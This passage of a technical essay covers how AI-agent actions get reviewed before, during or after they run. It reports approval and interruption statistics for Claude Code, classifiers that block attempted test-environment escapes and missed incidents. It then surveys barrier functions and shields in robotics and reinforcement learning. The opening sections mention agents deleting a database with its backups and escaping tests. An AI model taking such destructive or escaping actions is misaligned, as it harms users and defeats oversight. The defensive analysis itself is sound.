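Review that runs alongside the work doesn't slow the agent, but each unreviewed action takes effect immediately. Such review can prevent harm only if the verdict arrives before the hazard step, or if another component holds back the effects, as *Kairos* does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. In early January 2026, only about one such stretch in a thousand lasted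 more than 45 minutes. OpenAI's half-hour limit for human review is 40 times the median, so most stretches would be over long before a reviewer with that limit had looked at them. The Claude Code figures cover interactive sessions, and agents left to work in the background may run for longer.

After-the-fact review examines the transcript when the work is done. It can't prevent the original harm, but it can limit further damage and reveal what the gate missed. It can also miss incidents. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for intrusions and found three incidents, but it missed the one from January because it overlooked a set of transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts with a simple filter and had Claude review the 9.2 million selected ones more closely. That search found no further case of similar severity. The false police tip, which Anthropic considers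 much less severe, came to light 19 days after the company published this result.

The three kinds of review work best together. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and then alerts a person, who can respond an hour later without making that action more dangerous. As with the ten seconds in the driving regulation, the automatic part keeps the situation safe until a human is ready. Separate monitors search finished transcripts. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has also built tools that blocked every case from its October report in its own tests, but success on known cases is weak evidence of how the tools will handle new ones.

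### What people do with approval prompts

Human reviewers can miss dangerous actions even when the agent waits for their approval. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. Most proposed actions are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in Anthropic's later comparison with the classifier, human reviewers also let most of the clearly dangerous commands through.

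Users also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. These differences may also reflect the product's settings, which required manual approval by default at the time, or the harder tasks that experienced users take on.

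The interruptions don't show that people would step in before an irreversible action. People most often interrupted to provide technical context or corrections (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). They were also less involved in complex tasks, where supervision is harder. The classifier detected some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because it sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

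The content of the prompts may be part of the problem. In another study of Claude Code, Anthropic estimates that people make about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of those on how to do it. A prompt to approve a command is about how to do the task, which users mostly leave to the agent. They may be better able to decide whether customer data should leave the company, but prompting them about that requires a monitor that can work out what the command would do.

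### Undo as a substitute for foresight

If an action can be undone, the monitor doesn't have to recognise the danger beforehand. Suppose the system holds back an effect for some time before releasing it. The condition for a successful intervention then becomes

lead time + holding time ≥ detection delay + decision delay + time the fallback needs to work.

Holding the customer-feedback email for half an hour gives the human reviewer from the earlier example enough time, even if the agent proposes the email in its first step. The monitor needs no forecast, but every email held this way arrives half an hour late. That delay is acceptable for a weekly summary, but a log-in code that lasts ten minutes would expire before it arrived.

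Staged writes do the same for files, as with the private copies in *Kairos*, and a database transaction does it for a group of changes. Until a final "commit" makes the changes permanent, the system can discard the whole group, which avoids the half-finished state that an ordinary halt can leave. Both methods let the monitor judge the combined result of many steps, but somebody still has to detect the problem before the release or commit.

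Backups can undo a change after it has taken effect. If the system saves a copy every 24 hours, restoring the latest one loses up to a day of legitimate work. The system must also keep each copy for longer than it takes to discover the damage. A backup deleted after 30 days would not have helped with a mistake that went unnoticed for 72 days, as the police tip did.

The agent must not be able to delete the backup as well. In the PocketOS case, the backups were on the same storage volume as the database, so the agent's request deleted both. Railway, the hosting company, later recovered the data and changed the interface the agent had used so that deletions would take effect only after a delay, as they already did elsewhere in its product. A delay at the hosting company protects customers from any agent, including one whose monitor has failed.

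None of these methods can recall information that an outsider has already read. Replacing a stolen password, for example, only prevents its further use. People may also act on a mistaken payment or message before anyone discovers the mistake, and a refund or correction can then compensate for only some of the harm. Holding an action back fails if the agent needs a real answer to continue, as with a web request, or if waiting is harmful, as with steering a car. In these cases the monitor must recognise the danger before the action takes effect.

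### How many actions are irreversible

Irreversible actions appear to be rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from customers' agents and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, slightly more than half of all 100-call runs would contain at least one. In practice, irreversible calls are probably concentrated in certain kinds of agents, since an agent that answers customers sends far more emails than one that edits code.

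The share of irreversible calls is a rough estimate. Claude judged each call from its context, and Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were only simulated. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls, and its many repeated file edits lower the share. Anthropic couldn't connect the calls into complete runs, so a call that moves a file into a workspace folder would look reversible even if a nightly job later published everything in that folder.

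Because so few actions are irreversible, a designer could let reversible calls run freely and make the agent wait for a person only before irreversible ones. The agent would then pause less than once per 100 calls, provided the monitor can tell the two apart. If the monitor caught every irreversible call but also flagged 1% of the reversible ones, more than half of the pauses would be unnecessary.

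## Barrier functions and their horizons

The shield for the water tank found the point of no return by checking all 602 states of a model. A car's speed and distance can take any value, so a shield can't check every state. Control engineers often use a *barrier function* instead, which is a formula that turns the current state into one number, a safety margin. The monitor limits how fast that number may fall.

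### The margin and its permitted rate of decrease

Write x for the state and h(x) for the margin. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0. At each step, the monitor, which control engineers call a *safety filter* in this role, receives the action that the ordinary controller proposes. It permits only actions for which

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now).

The designer chooses γ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. With γ = 0.2, the margin may shrink by at most a fifth of its current value in one step. Each new value is at least a fixed fraction of the last, so a margin that starts at zero or above never becomes negative. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one, usually by minimising the squared difference between them. A proposed action that meets the condition goes through unchanged.

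For the agent that leaks a customer list one name at a time, suppose the designer sets a limit of 100 names and uses the number still allowed as the margin. With γ = 1, the agent may send all 100 in one message. With γ = 0.2, each message may contain at most a fifth of the names still allowed, so the first may contain 20 and, if all 20 are sent, the second may contain 16. A valid barrier function requires every state in the safe set to offer at least one action that meets the condition. The margin satisfies this requirement because the filter can always refuse a message, which leaves the margin unchanged.

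A designer who already has a set of recoverable states can turn it into a margin. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) does this for linear systems whose recoverable set is convex, meaning it has no dents or holes. The method shrinks the set towards its centre until its edge touches the current state. If the edge touches at 70% of the original size, the margin h is 0.3. With γ = 1, the filter intervenes only when the next step would leave the set, as a shield does. With a smaller γ, it intervenes earlier and corrects more smoothly.

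They confirmed this on an electric motor with γ between 0.2 and 1. The motor's controller has 150 microseconds for each step, and the filter needed at most 28 microseconds. They also simulated a car at 30 km/h with a constant steering command that would have taken it more than 0.3 m off its line. The filter ran 20 times a second, and γ = 0.05 produced an earlier and smoother correction than γ = 0.1. Over a full second, the car must keep at least 36% of its margin with γ = 0.05 and at least 12% with γ = 0.1. These percentages depend on the number of steps in a second, so γ is hard to interpret without the step length.

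### A barrier function for the braking car

Suppose the car from the earlier example drives towards a wall at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². The filter runs ten times a second, and for now the brakes respond at once. The obvious margin, the distance *d* to the wall, fails because the states with *d* ≥ 0 include a car 10 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. That car needs 40 m to stop, so it will crash whatever the value of γ.

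The one-step condition also detects the danger too late. In a tenth of a second the car covers 2 m without braking and 1.975 m with full braking. A filter with γ = 1 would let it continue at full speed until less than 2 m remained, and almost immediately after that no action would meet the condition. Wiltz, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Construction of Control Barrier Functions Using Predictions with Finite Horizon*, report the same problem in a simulated vehicle passing three round obstacles. When they used the raw distance as the margin, the filter could be left with no permitted action and no longer guaranteed collision avoidance.

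A valid barrier function subtracts the braking distance:

h = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

This is the distance that would remain if the car made an emergency stop now. During full braking, *d* and the braking distance shrink by the same amount, so h stays constant. Full braking therefore meets the condition from every state with h ≥ 0, whatever the value of γ. The filter still checks only one step, but the formula for h accounts for a complete four-second stop. If the brakes respond after 0.5 s, the designer must also subtract the 10 m that the car covers in that time, which brings the total subtracted to the 50 m calculated earlier.

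The next table shows the effect of γ when the ordinary controller wants to hold 20 m/s and the brakes respond at once.

| γ | Distance at which braking begins | Lead time | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 m | 2.1 s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 60 m | 3.0 s | about 4.7 m/s² |
| 0.05 | 80 m | 4.0 s | about 3.7 m/s² |

With γ = 1 the car reaches full braking almost immediately, whereas with γ = 0.1 the braking builds up over about four seconds. The car stops before the wall in all three cases because the formula accounts for the braking distance. The value of γ determines how much earlier than necessary the filter begins to act.

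Fighter pilots would want γ close to 1 because they prefer a late, hard pull-up. A passenger in a car might prefer 0.05, but that setting also slows the car when the driver meant to brake at 60 m anyway or the obstacle would have moved out of the way.

### Margins from a simulated fallback

Most systems have no formula as simple as the braking distance. For these, the filter can simulate the fallback from the current state for *T* seconds and use the smallest raw margin along the path as *h*. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) calls the result a *policy control barrier function*, after the policy that serves as the fallback. For the braking car, the raw margin is the distance to the wall. It is smallest once the car has stopped, where it equals *d* − *v*²/(2*a*), the same value the formula gives.

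The filter uses the simulation to measure the margin, then permits any action that doesn't reduce the margin too fast. It doesn't have to carry out the fallback.

A simulation that ends too early overestimates the margin. After 2 s of full braking, the car has covered 30 m and is still moving at 10 m/s. With *T* = 2 s, a car 35 m from the wall would appear to have 5 m to spare, although it needs 40 m to stop. Knoedler and colleagues prove that the finite simulation gives a valid barrier function if, whenever it finds no violation, the smallest margin occurs before the simulation ends. A fallback that always brings the system to a safe resting state within a known time meets this requirement.

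They tested different horizons on a simulated Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. The filter had to keep the Segway within position limits and its handlebar within 54° of upright while the ordinary controller commanded maximum acceleration. For each horizon, they compared the states that the filter classified as safe with those from which it actually kept the Segway safe for 30 s.

With a 5 s horizon, the filter overestimated the safe region, and some runs that began inside its boundary became unsafe. With 10 s, the boundary came much closer to the true one. Extending the horizon to 30 s did not visibly shrink the region further, so 10 s was enough for this vehicle and this fallback. The test used an exact model of the Segway and no disturbances.

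The filter also needs an estimate of how strongly each action changes the margin, and a coarse simulation can get this wrong. For example, a car braking from 22 m/s stops after 4.4 s and 48.4 m. A simulation that records its position once a second puts the farthest point at 48 m, reached after 4 s. That distance is nearly right, but the simulation also implies that each extra metre per second of speed adds 4 m to the stopping distance, when it actually adds about 4.4 m. Knoedler and colleagues reduce this error by fitting a smooth curve through the simulated margins and taking its lowest point, which may lie between two time steps.

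An error in the model can be just as dangerous as a short horizon. In six flights with a small quadcopter, the filter simulated 5 s ahead. The version that assumed a perfect model let the quadcopter hit the obstacle every time. A robust version simulated 64 possible disturbances, used the worst result as its margin and avoided every collision. The simpler version also became safe when the researchers made the permitted rate of decrease small enough, so early intervention can compensate for a poor model. However, they note that a designer can hardly know the right value beforehand.

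### How long the horizon has to be

Wiltz and colleagues calculate a sufficient horizon from how well the system can manoeuvre. Their margin also comes from a simulated path, but the path must reach a state from which the system can stay safe indefinitely, which is a form of terminal condition. They choose the path whose smallest margin is largest instead of following a fixed fallback.

Their example is a vehicle that cannot stop. It has a top speed of 5 m/s and a minimum turning radius *r* of 2.79 m, taking the paper's unitless figures as metres and seconds, and it must avoid a round obstacle with radius *R* = 5 m. It counts as out of danger once it is at least a distance δ from the obstacle and no longer approaching it. There are two ways to get there. The vehicle can continue straight ahead for at most 2(*R* + δ), or it can turn away in a half circle of length π*r* and drive up to δ further.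 A sufficient horizon is therefore

min{2(*R* + δ), π*r* + δ} / *v*max.

The straight path may pass through the obstacle, because this calculation only determines how long the simulation needs to run. The margin then excludes paths that collide.

With δ = *r*, the two distances are 15.6 m and 11.6 m, and the shorter one takes 2.3 s. The paper gives a bound of 4 for this example, which doesn't match its formula, but its simulation used 6, which satisfies both bounds. For a 1 m obstacle, the bound falls to 1.5 s. Above a radius of about 3 m, the half circle is the shorter way out, so the bound stays at 2.3 s for any larger obstacle. This assumes, as the paper's model does, that the vehicle can turn as tightly at full speed as at low speed.

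Wiltz and colleagues prove that a longer horizon can only enlarge the set of states their method recognises as safe, because the vehicle has more time to reach its destination. In the Segway test, by contrast, a longer horizon made the set smaller, because the simulation stopped after *T* seconds and running it for longer exposed more dangers. A horizon that is too short therefore endangers the Segway, but it causes a filter whose simulation must end in a safe state to reject states that are safe.

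*Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Turpin-Aguayo, Freire and Nicotra, 2026) measures the effect of such unnecessary restriction on a simulated F-16. Its fallback brings the aircraft to steady flight in exactly *T* seconds, and *T* is the main setting the designer has to tune. If *T* is short, the aircraft can reach steady flight within its limits from only a few states. The filter kept the aircraft within its limits with horizons of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5 s, but with 0.05 s the aircraft took longer to settle into a steeper climb. Beyond about 0.2 s, a longer horizon brought little improvement, while the average computing time rose from 11.8 ms at 0.2 s to 14.5 ms at 0.5 s.

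The ground-collision example for the same type of aircraft needed a horizon of 2.6 s to simulate the pull-up. The horizons differ because the filters have to prevent different harms. Turpin-Aguayo and colleagues limit quantities such as the pitch angle and the control surfaces, which respond much faster than the aircraft can change its flight path.

### Actions that take effect late

When an action takes effect only after a delay, a filter that checks only the next step checks an outcome it can no longer influence. *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) therefore compares the present margin with the margin several steps later, assuming the system repeats the same action until then. The filter recalculates at every step, so the system doesn't have to repeat the action in practice.

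In the first simulation, an object had to reach a target position without exceeding a speed limit, and each command took effect one step late. With a horizon of one step, the object broke the limit. With a horizon of three steps, it stayed within all its limits, even when the target lay outside the permitted area. The filter's model did not include the delay. The designer only had to choose a horizon longer than the delay, without knowing the delay's exact length.

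The second test used a simulated aircraft with two rotors, which has to tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The filter's model left out the tilting. At 5 ms per step, a horizon of 8 steps (40 ms) was too short. The aircraft stayed within its limits with 20 steps (100 ms) for horizontal movement and 80 steps (400 ms) for vertical movement. These results cover only a few horizons, so they don't establish that every horizon longer than the delay will work.

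In the braking example, a delay of 0.5 s lasts five filter steps, so a command given now can first affect the car's speed during the sixth step. A direct comparison of margins must therefore cover at least six steps. Raw distance would still be a poor margin over that horizon, because six steps cover only a small part of the stop.

### What a filter can certify with limited sensing

So far, the filter has known where every obstacle is. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) considers robots that discover obstacles as they move. At each sensor update, the filter simulates a library of fallbacks, such as stopping, swerving or entering a side room. If one of them stays clear of all known and predicted obstacles for *T* seconds, the filter can certify it as safe for that period, provided its model and its picture of the surroundings are correct. The next sensor update may reveal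 an obstacle that invalidates the certificate.

For a guarantee without a time limit, every fallback must also yield a valid barrier function and end in a set of states where the robot can safely remain. Neither the robot's behaviour nor the obstacles may change in ways the filter doesn't account for. When no fallback passes the check, the filter carries out the one with the largest margin, without any guarantee.

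A car can avoid hitting stationary obstacles by treating everything beyond its sensor range as occupied. If it detects obstacles 40 m ahead, brakes at 5 m/s² and has a delay of 0.5 s, it can always stop in time at speeds up to about 64 km/h. At 72 km/h it needs 50 m to stop, so it could hit an obstacle first detected at 40 m, however far ahead the monitor simulates.

Kim and colleagues tested their filter in a simulated hospital, where a robot had to avoid 50 people and make way for stretchers that filled the corridor. The stretchers moved at 3.0 m/s and the robot at no more than 2.85 m/s, so it couldn't escape by retreating along the corridor. The filter simulated 7.2 s ahead, but the robot detected moving obstacles only within 24 m and in its line of sight. If the robot and a stretcher approached each other at full speed, they would cover 24 m in 4.1 s, so the sensors limited the lead time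 more than the horizon did.

The robot reached its goal in 86 of 100 cases. In 12 cases it collided or the filter found no permitted action, and in two it ran out of time. The best method with a single fallback succeeded in 14 cases, but that fallback only retraced the robot's route and could not take it into a side room.

A comparison of two rules for choosing fallbacks from the same library is more informative. For each fallback that passes the check, the filter calculates which actions it could permit next. The full version chooses the fallback that leaves the widest range of actions, then takes the permitted action closest to the proposal. A variant chose the fallback that required the smallest immediate correction and succeeded in only one case. Kim and colleagues explain that this rule tended to keep the robot on its route until too little time or space remained to avoid the stretchers.

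In another simulation, a car travelling at 10 m/s had to avoid obstacles on black ice. The ice had a quarter of the usual friction, which makes the braking distance about four times as long. The car had no information about the ice until reaching it, so any certificate issued before then relied on the wrong friction. The full version had no failures in 100 runs, compared with 34 for the variant that minimised the immediate correction. An older method with several fallbacks also minimised the immediate correction and had no failures, so that rule doesn't always lead to late action. But it took 494 ms per step, compared with 6 ms for the new filter.

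The library also has to contain a suitable fallback. Kim and colleagues prove that a fallback is safe if it stays less than 1 m throughout from a manoeuvre that would clear all obstacles by at least 1 m. In a simulated warehouse with moving obstacles, a drone failed in 8 of 100 runs when the library had four escape directions and in none when it had 64.

### Counting the corrections that come later

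A filter that always makes the smallest correction now may need many larger ones later, even if it keeps the system safe. For the braking car, suppose the penalty for a correction is its square, added up over time. Braking at 5 m/s² for 4 s gives a total penalty of 25 × 4 = 100, while starting at 80 m and braking at 2.5 m/s² for 8 s gives 6.25 × 8 = 50. A filter with γ = 1 still lets the car pass the 80 m mark without braking, because making no correction has no penalty at that moment.

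Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, add an estimate of these later costs to the filter. For a given state, the *intervention cost-to-go* is the smallest total of squared corrections still needed from there on, if every action meets the barrier condition. Calculating it exactly would mean solving a long planning problem at each step, so they train a neural network, *W*, to estimate it. They then compute

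*r* = *W*(next) − *W*(now) + squared correction now.

With a perfect estimate, *r* is the extra cost of choosing an action instead of the best one, so it is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one. Passing the controller's proposal unchanged can therefore have a high *r*, even though the immediate correction is zero.

The filter chooses the action that minimises

½ (squared correction now) + (λ/2) δ²

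under two conditions. The action must meet the barrier condition, and *r* must not exceed η + δ. The number η is a tolerance, δ is the amount by which *r* exceeds it, and λ sets the penalty for that excess. The researchers used η = 0 and λ = 20. Since δ can be as large as necessary, the network can never rule out all the actions that the barrier condition permits. If the network's estimate is poor, the filter may correct too much or at the wrong time, but the safety guarantee remains as long as the model of the system is right and the barrier function is valid.

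The filter was tested on a simulated drone that had to fly about 14 m to its goal past two spherical obstacles with radii of 2.0 and 1.8 m. Each run lasted 90 steps of 0.15 s. The barrier function was the drone's clearance from an obstacle, adjusted by how far the drone would approach or recede in 0.6 s at its current speed. All filters used this barrier function with γ = 0.2.

To train the network, an offline solver searched for the cheapest safe plan from thousands of states, which yielded 7,619 cost estimates from 800 starting points. The researchers chose λ and η on 40 further starting points and tested the filter on another 100. They compared it with three others:

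- The standard filter minimises only the current correction.
- A task-based filter, from work by Alipour Shahraki and Lessard, starts from a command that takes the future cost of the flight into account but ignores the obstacles, and then picks the nearest permitted action.
- A predictive filter plans 15 steps (2.25 s) ahead and minimises the sum of the corrections over that horizon.

| Filter | Mean total correction | Saving against the standard filter | Mean computing time per step |
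|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200.5 | – | 0.31 ms |
| Task-based | 188.8 | 5.8% | 0.50 ms |
| Learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 49.5% | 3.31 ms |
| Predictive, 15 steps | 83.8 | 58.2% | 24.97 ms |

From each of the 100 starting points, the learned filter needed less correction than both the standard and task-based filters. Two more networks, trained on the same data from different random initial values, reduced correction by 50.6% and 49.2%.

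One run from a standstill shows where the saving comes from. At the first step, the controller's proposal met the barrier condition, so the standard filter passed it unchanged, which added 2.04 to the total cost by the network's estimate. The new filter made a correction that added 0.72 but reduced the estimated later cost by 0.70, for a net increase of 0.02. Over the whole run, its corrections totaled 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the standard filter and 74.4 for the best solution found offline. The drone's smallest clearance also increased, from about 6 cm with the standard filter to about 22 cm with the new one.

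After a run, the method can also give an upper limit on the total correction without knowing the true optimum. Adding up *r* over all steps cancels every value of *W* except the first and the last, so with η = 0 the total correction can't exceed *W*(start) − *W*(end) plus the sum of all δ. In this run the limit was 100.7, less than half of what the standard filter needed. The same check confirmed an improvement in 299 of 300 combinations of network and starting point. It requires both runs to be complete, so a designer can't use it to predict whether the filter will help.

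All four filters brought the drone safely to its goal in every test, so the study shows that a filter can reduce corrections, but not that it can reduce accidents. In the hospital test, by contrast, the smallest immediate correction often led to failure. The drone study also kept the obstacles in the same places during training and testing, and the filter's model of the drone was exact. If the obstacles or the ordinary controller changed, the cost-to-go would change too, and the network would have to be retrained.

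The predictive filter needed no training and saved more than the learned estimate did. Its slowest recorded step took 81 ms, within the 150 ms available, so a horizon of 2.25 s was the better choice for this drone. The learned estimate becomes useful when the system has to react faster or its computer is slower.

The total of squared corrections is also an incomplete measure of good timing. In the braking example, starting at 160 m would halve the total again, to 25, and starting even earlier would reduce it further. The measure does not penalize lost time or braking for an obstacle that later moves away.

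## Shields that simulate a fallback before each action

Instead of using a numerical margin, a monitor can test before each action whether the fallback could still bring the system to safety afterwards. *Model predictive shielding* does this by simulation. It only has to check the state the proposed action leads to, so unlike the shield for the water tank, it doesn't need a complete set of recoverable states computed in advance.

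### The algorithm and its guarantee

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, developed the method for robots whose controllers learn by trial and error, known as reinforcement learning. The designer provides a simulator, a fallback and a set of *resting states*, in which the fallback can keep the robot safe indefinitely. A walking robot can rest by standing upright, a quadcopter by hovering and a swimming robot by treading water. At every time step, the shield does the following:

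1. It simulates one step of the proposed action.
2. From the resulting state, it simulates the fallback for up to *N* steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches a resting state without entering an unsafe state on the way, the shield carries out the proposed action.
4. Otherwise, it carries out one step of the fallback.

The shield then checks the next proposal. A robot that has begun to brake doesn't have to stop completely, because the learned controller takes over again as soon as one of its proposals passes.

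The car that drives at 20 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² without delay travels 2 m if it holds its speed for another tenth of a second, and then needs 40 m to stop. The shield therefore accepts this action as long as the wall is at least 42 m away. The barrier function with γ = 1 begins to brake at the same point. But this shield can only accept an action or replace it with the fallback, so its corrections are abrupt. A *predictive safety filter* instead searches for a safe path at every step and changes the proposed action as little as possible. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes the shield as a variant of this filter that simulates a fixed fallback instead of searching.

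Each simulation covers only *N* steps, but the safety guarantee has no time limit. Suppose the robot's present state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback can bring the robot safely to rest within *N* steps. If the shield accepts the proposed action, its simulation has confirmed that the next state is also recoverable. If the shield rejects the action, the robot takes one step along the fallback's path to rest, which leaves a shorter path. A robot already at rest stays there. The next state is therefore recoverable in every case, and the same argument applies at each later step. Control theorists call this property *recursive feasibility*.

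The proof assumes that the robot starts in a resting state and that the fallback keeps it safe there. The simulator must predict the robot's movements exactly, which rules out random disturbances, and the sensors must locate every obstacle correctly. If obstacles move, the simulation must include their movement. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) tests the fallback against obstacles' predicted positions instead of their current ones, so the filter can intervene while the fallback still works.

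The proof assumes nothing about the learned controller, which can be an untested neural network. The fallback doesn't have to work from every state. If a simulation fails or takes too long, the shield can reject the action, because the previous check already showed that the fallback leads to safety.

### A two-second simulation of a braking car

The requirement that the simulation end in a resting state is called a terminal condition. The braking car shows the effect of this condition when the simulation is too short. Suppose the shield simulates only 2 s of braking. This example ignores the tenth of a second that the proposed action takes.

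Without a terminal condition, the shield accepts an action if the simulated car hits nothing within those 2 s. It therefore accepts an action with a wall 35 m ahead, although the car needs 40 m to stop. The shield first rejects an action when about 30 m remain, the distance the car covers in 2 s of braking. The car then brakes fully and hits the wall at about 10 m/s. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes the general problem that a plan can satisfy every constraint within its horizon and still end at high speed, close to an obstacle just beyond that horizon.

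The terminal condition requires the simulated car to be stationary after 2 s. The car can't stop that quickly from above 10 m/s, so the shield rejects any action that would take it past that speed, even if the nearest wall is a kilometre away.

If the simulation covers *T* seconds of braking at deceleration *a*, the terminal condition limits the car's speed to *aT*. Without the condition, a car that approaches the wall at a higher speed *v* hits it at *v* − *aT*.

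| Simulated braking | Highest speed allowed with the terminal condition | Speed at impact without it, from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 5 m/s | 15 m/s |
| 2 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 3 s | 15 m/s | 5 m/s |
| 4 s | 20 m/s | 0 m/s |

A short horizon thus makes a shield with a terminal condition too cautious and a shield without one unsafe. At 4 s the two checks agree because the car has stopped by the end of the simulation. A longer simulation wouldn't change any decision for a car that never exceeds 20 m/s. The horizon has to be long enough for the fallback to stop the car from the highest speed the designer wants to allow.

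Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* that when a filter with a terminal condition has a horizon of zero, states count as recoverable only if they are already known to be safe to remain in. A longer horizon adds more recoverable states.

### Reducing the shield's caution

Bastani tested this extreme case on a simulated cart that had to move right while keeping a pole within 0.15 radians (about 9°) of vertical. With *N* = 100, the cart made good progress. With *N* = 0, it barely moved, because it could not leave its resting states. Both versions were safe in all 100 test runs.

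Without a shield, the learned controller travelled furthest, and it was safe in runs of 200 steps, the length used in training, but this was poor evidence that it would be safe in longer runs. In runs of 1,000 steps, nearly all the states it visited were unsafe, while both shielded versions remained safe throughout.

Even when a monitor looks far enough ahead, a fallback designed only for safety can prevent the agent from finishing its task. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) describes simulated robots that had to reach a goal inside rotating walls with a small opening. When a robot tried to pass through at the wrong moment, the original shield pushed it back outside, often repeatedly.

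Their *dynamic* shield keeps the original test for accepting or rejecting an action but looks for a more useful replacement when it rejects one. A planner searches five steps ahead for the actions that bring the most reward, using a learned estimate of the reward after that. Every state in the plan must be one from which the original fallback can still bring the robot to rest. If the planner finds nothing, the original fallback takes over. The five-step horizon affects the robot's progress, but its safety still depends on the longer simulation of the fallback.

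In eight tasks with moving obstacles, the dynamic shield intervened an average of 21 times per run, 76% less than the original shield's 90. In one version of the hardest task, with two thick rotating walls, interventions fell from 240 to 24, and the robot's score rose from −0.9 to 13.0. The researchers repeated this task with planning horizons of one, five and nine steps. One step gave much worse results than five. With nine steps, the robot learned faster than with five, but its final performance was about the same.

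Letting the agent continue for longer before the simulated fallback begins can also make a shield less cautious. The original shield rejects an action if the fallback would fail right after it, even if the agent's own plan is safe. The *gatekeeper* method tests several possible times to switch to the fallback, chooses the latest one that works, and lets the agent act freely until then. Kim, Menon and colleagues prove that the original shield is a special case of gatekeeper with only one possible switching time, so gatekeeper leaves the agent alone in every state where the shield would, and possibly in others.

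Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, a level crossing takes up the road between 41 and 51 m ahead, and no train is near. If the car holds its speed for 0.1 s and then brakes, it stops at 42 m, on the tracks. The original shield therefore brakes at once. Gatekeeper also checks holding the speed for 0.6 s and then braking, which would stop the car at 52 m, beyond the crossing, so it doesn't intervene. To do this, it must simulate the agent's own driving as well as the braking. That is easy for a controller whose program is available but much harder for an agent whose next steps depend on web pages it hasn't read yet.

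### Looking ahead without a resting state

Some shields have no terminal condition, usually because nobody has defined a resting state. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) describes one for game-playing agents. The paper defines 43 safety rules for Atari games, such as avoiding cars in Freeway and not overheating the gun in Assault. The shield used the game emulator as its simulator, so its predictions were exact.

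Before each action, the shield looks for a continuation that breaks no rule for a fixed number of steps, called the *prescience bound*. It rejects an action that has no such continuation. If every action fails this test, the agent carries out its original choice.

A bound of three steps was enough to fix all the violations that the researchers considered simple. With a bound of five, two agents trained by different methods satisfied every *shallow* rule, meaning one whose violation can still be avoided ten frames or fewer beforehand. But in every run, as without the shield, the first agent still broke 26 of the 43 rules and the second broke 21.

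One rule for Bowling forbids a throw that misses all the pins. The miss happens hundreds of frames after the throw, so a five-step simulation cannot detect a bad throw. Adding a terminal condition would not help, because the ball would still be rolling after five steps and the shield would have to reject every throw, just as the two-second simulation rejects every speed above 10 m/s.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) replaced the exact emulator with a model learned from the agent's experience. Before each action, the shield simulates 512 possible futures over 15 steps. A learned estimate of later violations extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. The earlier *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) also used such an estimate to extend the look-ahead. If at least 99% of the simulated futures appear safe,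 the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a second controller, trained only to avoid violations, chooses the action.

These simulations follow the agent's behaviour instead of the fallback's. The shield therefore doesn't check whether the fallback can still prevent the predicted harm, and a designer has to know the required lead time to choose a long enough horizon.

Goodall and Belardinelli counted violations during 10 million steps of training in each of five games and compared the counts with those of the same learning system without a shield.

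| Game | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |

The agent's best scores with the shield were about as good as those without it, or better. The shielded agent still committed thousands of violations in every game, partly because the system had to learn the model and the fallback from scratch while playing. Each result comes from a single training run. In Enduro, a driving game in which the agent must not crash, two other learning methods had fewer violations without a shield.

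### What a longer simulation costs

The computing time for a single fixed fallback grows in proportion to the horizon, so a shield with *N* = 100 simulates at most about 100 steps per decision. The time needed to search through different actions grows much faster. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there are about 1.9 million possible sequences of five steps and 3.6 trillion of ten. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield usually avoids most of this work by testing the agent's own course first. The planner of Banerjee and colleagues explores only promising branches but still averaged 0.4 s per step when the shield intervened, which is too slow for a robot that needs ten decisions a second.

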